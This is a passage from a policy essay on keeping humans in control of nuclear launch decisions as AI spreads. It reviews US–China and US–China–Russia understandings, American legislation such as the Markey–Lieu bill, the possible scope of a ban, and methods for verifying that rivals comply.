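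It is plausible that Xi agreed to something like this. At the White House in September he had urged that AI remain under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). But an American minister's summary on television is poor evidence of what China has accepted. According to the headline on Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), published on 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. China's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), announces an action plan for a "relationship of strategic stability". Xi was using the term to describe the whole relationship, including trade and the fight against drugs, not in the arms controllers' sense.

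The third understanding came out of Trump's joint meeting with Xi and Vladimir Putin on 19 November, and its full text is public. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four points. The first three concern UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials. In the fourth, the leaders promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, and reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a statement Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first made in 1985. The text does not mention AI, launch decisions or human control.

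Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* that China and Russia announced the declaration, and Ulebor (2026) writes in *Trump, Putin, Xi agree to nuclear risk talks* that the White House issued it too. The declaration gives no date for the dialogue and does not mention arms reductions, which China refuses to discuss with two countries that have far more weapons. Putin told reporters that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters.

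| Understanding | Published text | AI named | Nuclear launch named | Who has confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | Yes, in each government's words | Yes | No | Both governments |
| US–China on humans and military AI, November | None cited | Yes | No | Bessent, for the United States |
| US–China–Russia declaration, November | Yes | No | No, only nuclear war and nuclear risks | All three governments |

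The sentence from Lima is therefore still the clearest joint statement by the United States and China on AI and nuclear launch. Neither the Chinese list from September nor the Shenzhen declaration repeats it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put Bessent's version in writing while giving up almost nothing.

Analysts also disagree about whether the new AI Dialogue should take up such questions. Paul Triolo hopes it can define red lines, including one for autonomous military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote him, want to limit it to exchanges between technical experts on testing and safeguards, and to leave red lines until the two sides trust each other more. They cite an AI meeting in Geneva in May 2024 that focused on military uses. The United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy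 officials, and the conversation drifted to trade. That poor meeting did not prevent the two countries' leaders from agreeing on one sentence in Lima six months later.

### What American law requires

In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, joined by the Democrat Don Beyer and the Republican Ken Buck, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have banned federal spending on any autonomous weapons system that, without meaningful human control, launches a nuclear weapon or selects or engages targets for such a launch. The bill defined meaningful human control as control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the time, location and manner of use. That Congress ended without passing it.

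The main argument for the bill is that a law is more permanent than a policy review, which a president can quietly abandon. Repealing a law takes a public vote. A spending ban would also constrain the officials and contractors who would have to build the system, years before any crisis. American diplomats could then ask other countries to make a promise that was already binding on the United States.

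Opponents can reply that the bill prohibits something no American commander has asked for, and that Congress may lack the power to tell a commander-in-chief how to carry out a nuclear order. Some would also rather leave an enemy unsure whether killing the president would prevent retaliation. That last argument is weak for a country with submarines at sea and other ways to pass on authority. The first has some merit, but a ban that gives up little is easiest to pass while nobody wants what it prohibits.

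A more serious weakness is that the bill regulates only weapons systems, so it would not cover a program used to warn the president that an attack is under way. The law would not apply even if the president followed the program's recommendation within seconds.

Congress did pass a weaker provision in the defence authorisation act for 2025. It declares as American policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, and lists three: the functioning of weapons, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. By including validation, the provision covers a part of the chain that most pledges ignore. But officials would judge for themselves whether AI compromises these safeguards, and the provision has no penalty. It is also narrower than the 2022 review because it covers how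 the president's decision is carried out but not how the president reaches it.

Other recent defence acts concern autonomous weapons in general. The act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it changes its directive on these weapons, and the act for 2025 requires annual reports on their approval and deployment until the end of 2029. These requirements would give legislators some notice if the Pentagon loosened its rules, though they were written with conventional weapons in mind.

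Applying the main texts to the three cases shows where they differ:

| Text | Leader approves in two minutes | Officer relays a validated order | Leader switches on automatic retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Allowed, if people also had control of the critical information | Allowed | Not allowed, because nobody would be in the loop at launch |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Allowed | Allowed, if a person made the decision | Arguable |
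| Bessent's account, 2026 | Allowed | Allowed | Arguable |
| Markey–Lieu bill, 2023 | Allowed | Allowed, if a person chose the targets and the time | Prohibited |

Every text permits the first case, which is the one most likely to occur.

### How far a prohibition should reach

A ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons has the widest support. A mistaken launch cannot be undone, and even the Soviet leadership, which feared a decapitating strike more than most, apparently refused to give up the chance to intervene. Opponents of a ban argue that a leader may be dead or have too little time to respond, but their argument holds only if there is no better way to preserve the ability to retaliate.

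A ban worded to prohibit launch by "artificial intelligence" could miss the most dangerous designs. The Soviet timer that would have fired command rockets by default needed no AI, so the Soviet Union could truthfully have said that its launch system contained none. Despite its title, the Markey–Lieu bill mostly avoids this problem because it defines an autonomous system by what it can do without further human action, regardless of the technology it uses.

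The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal that scientists and former politicians launched at the UN in September 2025, goes further and suggests, as one example, a ban on delegating launch authority "or critical command-and-control decisions" to AI. Those decisions could include raising the alert level, or releasing launch authority to subordinates after contact with the leader is lost. Such steps can be reversed, but they can frighten an adversary or remove the last safeguard before a launch. The ban would be difficult to apply to decisions that must be made quickly. Bomber crews, for example, have to start their engines early to escape an attack, and a commander might reasonably want software to sound that alarm.

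Excluding machine learning from early warning is more controversial. Supporters can point to the lack of data from a real nuclear attack and the risk that one model would process both infrared and radar readings. But staff would have to keep sorting thousands of false tracks by hand or with cruder rules, and might miss a real one. A total ban would also be hard to define, since warning software has used statistical methods for decades and nobody has drawn a clear line between those and machine learning.

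A narrower rule would provide most of the benefit. A state could use learned models anywhere as long as at least one complete chain, from sensor to display, contained none. Engineers could audit that chain by the old standards.

The argument for banning AI from advice is in some ways the strongest, because the ban addresses situations where a human formally decides but software has shaped everything the human knows. It is also the hardest ban to enforce. A chatbot's error can start with an analyst far outside the nuclear command, so officials would have to police ordinary office software across several agencies. The ban would also deny leaders a tool that might find the overlooked report showing that an alarm was false.

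A ban limited to the emergency conference would be practical, since only a few people take part and each could be told to brief from their own knowledge and the sensor displays. It would not remove errors that had entered the intelligence earlier. Requiring a link from each claim to its original source, and keeping some analysts who work without the shared tools, would probably do more to address these errors than a prohibition that people would break because it was inconvenient.

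### Checking that a rival has kept its word

Arms control treaties have mostly limited things that inspectors can count. Under New START, American and Russian teams could each make up to 18 inspections a year and check how many warheads a chosen missile carried. Inspectors have no similar way to check software, because a bunker looks the same whatever its computers are running, and technicians could replace a program minutes after the inspectors left.

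Reading the code would not be enough to verify a ban, and no state would allow it, because an inspector who can look for a forbidden function can also look for a way to break in. Cryptography helps a little. A state could deposit a short fingerprint of its launch software, which would change if even one character of the program changed. Inspectors could later confirm that the program was the same without reading it. More elaborate methods, called zero-knowledge proofs, can demonstrate certain facts about a program while keeping it secret. But none of these methods proves that the program being checked is the one connected to the missiles, or that no second computer is connected as well.

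Hardware is somewhat easier to verify. A state could install a switch in the launch circuit that can only be turned by hand, and show it to visitors. The visitors could confirm that the switch existed but could not rule out a bypass at another site, and the visit might reveal weaknesses.

In the third case, even perfect inspection of the software might not help. The same equipment can require an officer's approval one day and launch by itself the next if someone changes a setting during a crisis. Outsiders learned how Perimeter was supposed to work mainly from people who had built and operated it, after the Cold War had ended.

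How much verification matters depends on why states keep humans in control. A government that is safer with a human decision whatever its rivals do has no reason to cheat, so its pledge will hold without verification. MacCarthy and Schonander believe both Washington and Beijing concluded in 2024 that they were in this position. That is plausible for countries whose submarines would survive an attack, but less so for North Korea, which may see a real or pretended automatic response as its best protection against a strike on its leader.

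Even a sincere pledge does little to reassure a suspicious rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its adversary has secretly automated retaliation. It expects an honest adversary to sign a pledge 95% of the time and a cheating one 80% of the time, since a cheater loses nothing by signing. If the adversary signs, the government's estimate falls only to about 17%. A refusal would raise it to 50%. Real refusals are less revealing, because governments reject such texts for many reasons. The United States, for example, voted against the UN resolution after it had already made the resolution's central promise.

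Measures that are hard to fake would be more convincing. Officers from both sides could watch each other's launch drills, which would at least show what crews train to do. States could also share the results of their fail-safe reviews in outline. The most convincing step would be to store warheads away from missiles, because no program could then launch them, and satellites would have a fair chance of seeing the trucks that would bring the two together. Pakistan is believed still to store most of its weapons this way. The United States and Russia would have to give up rapid launch to do the same with their land-based missiles, and India is moving away from separate storage with its sealed missile canisters and its submarines.
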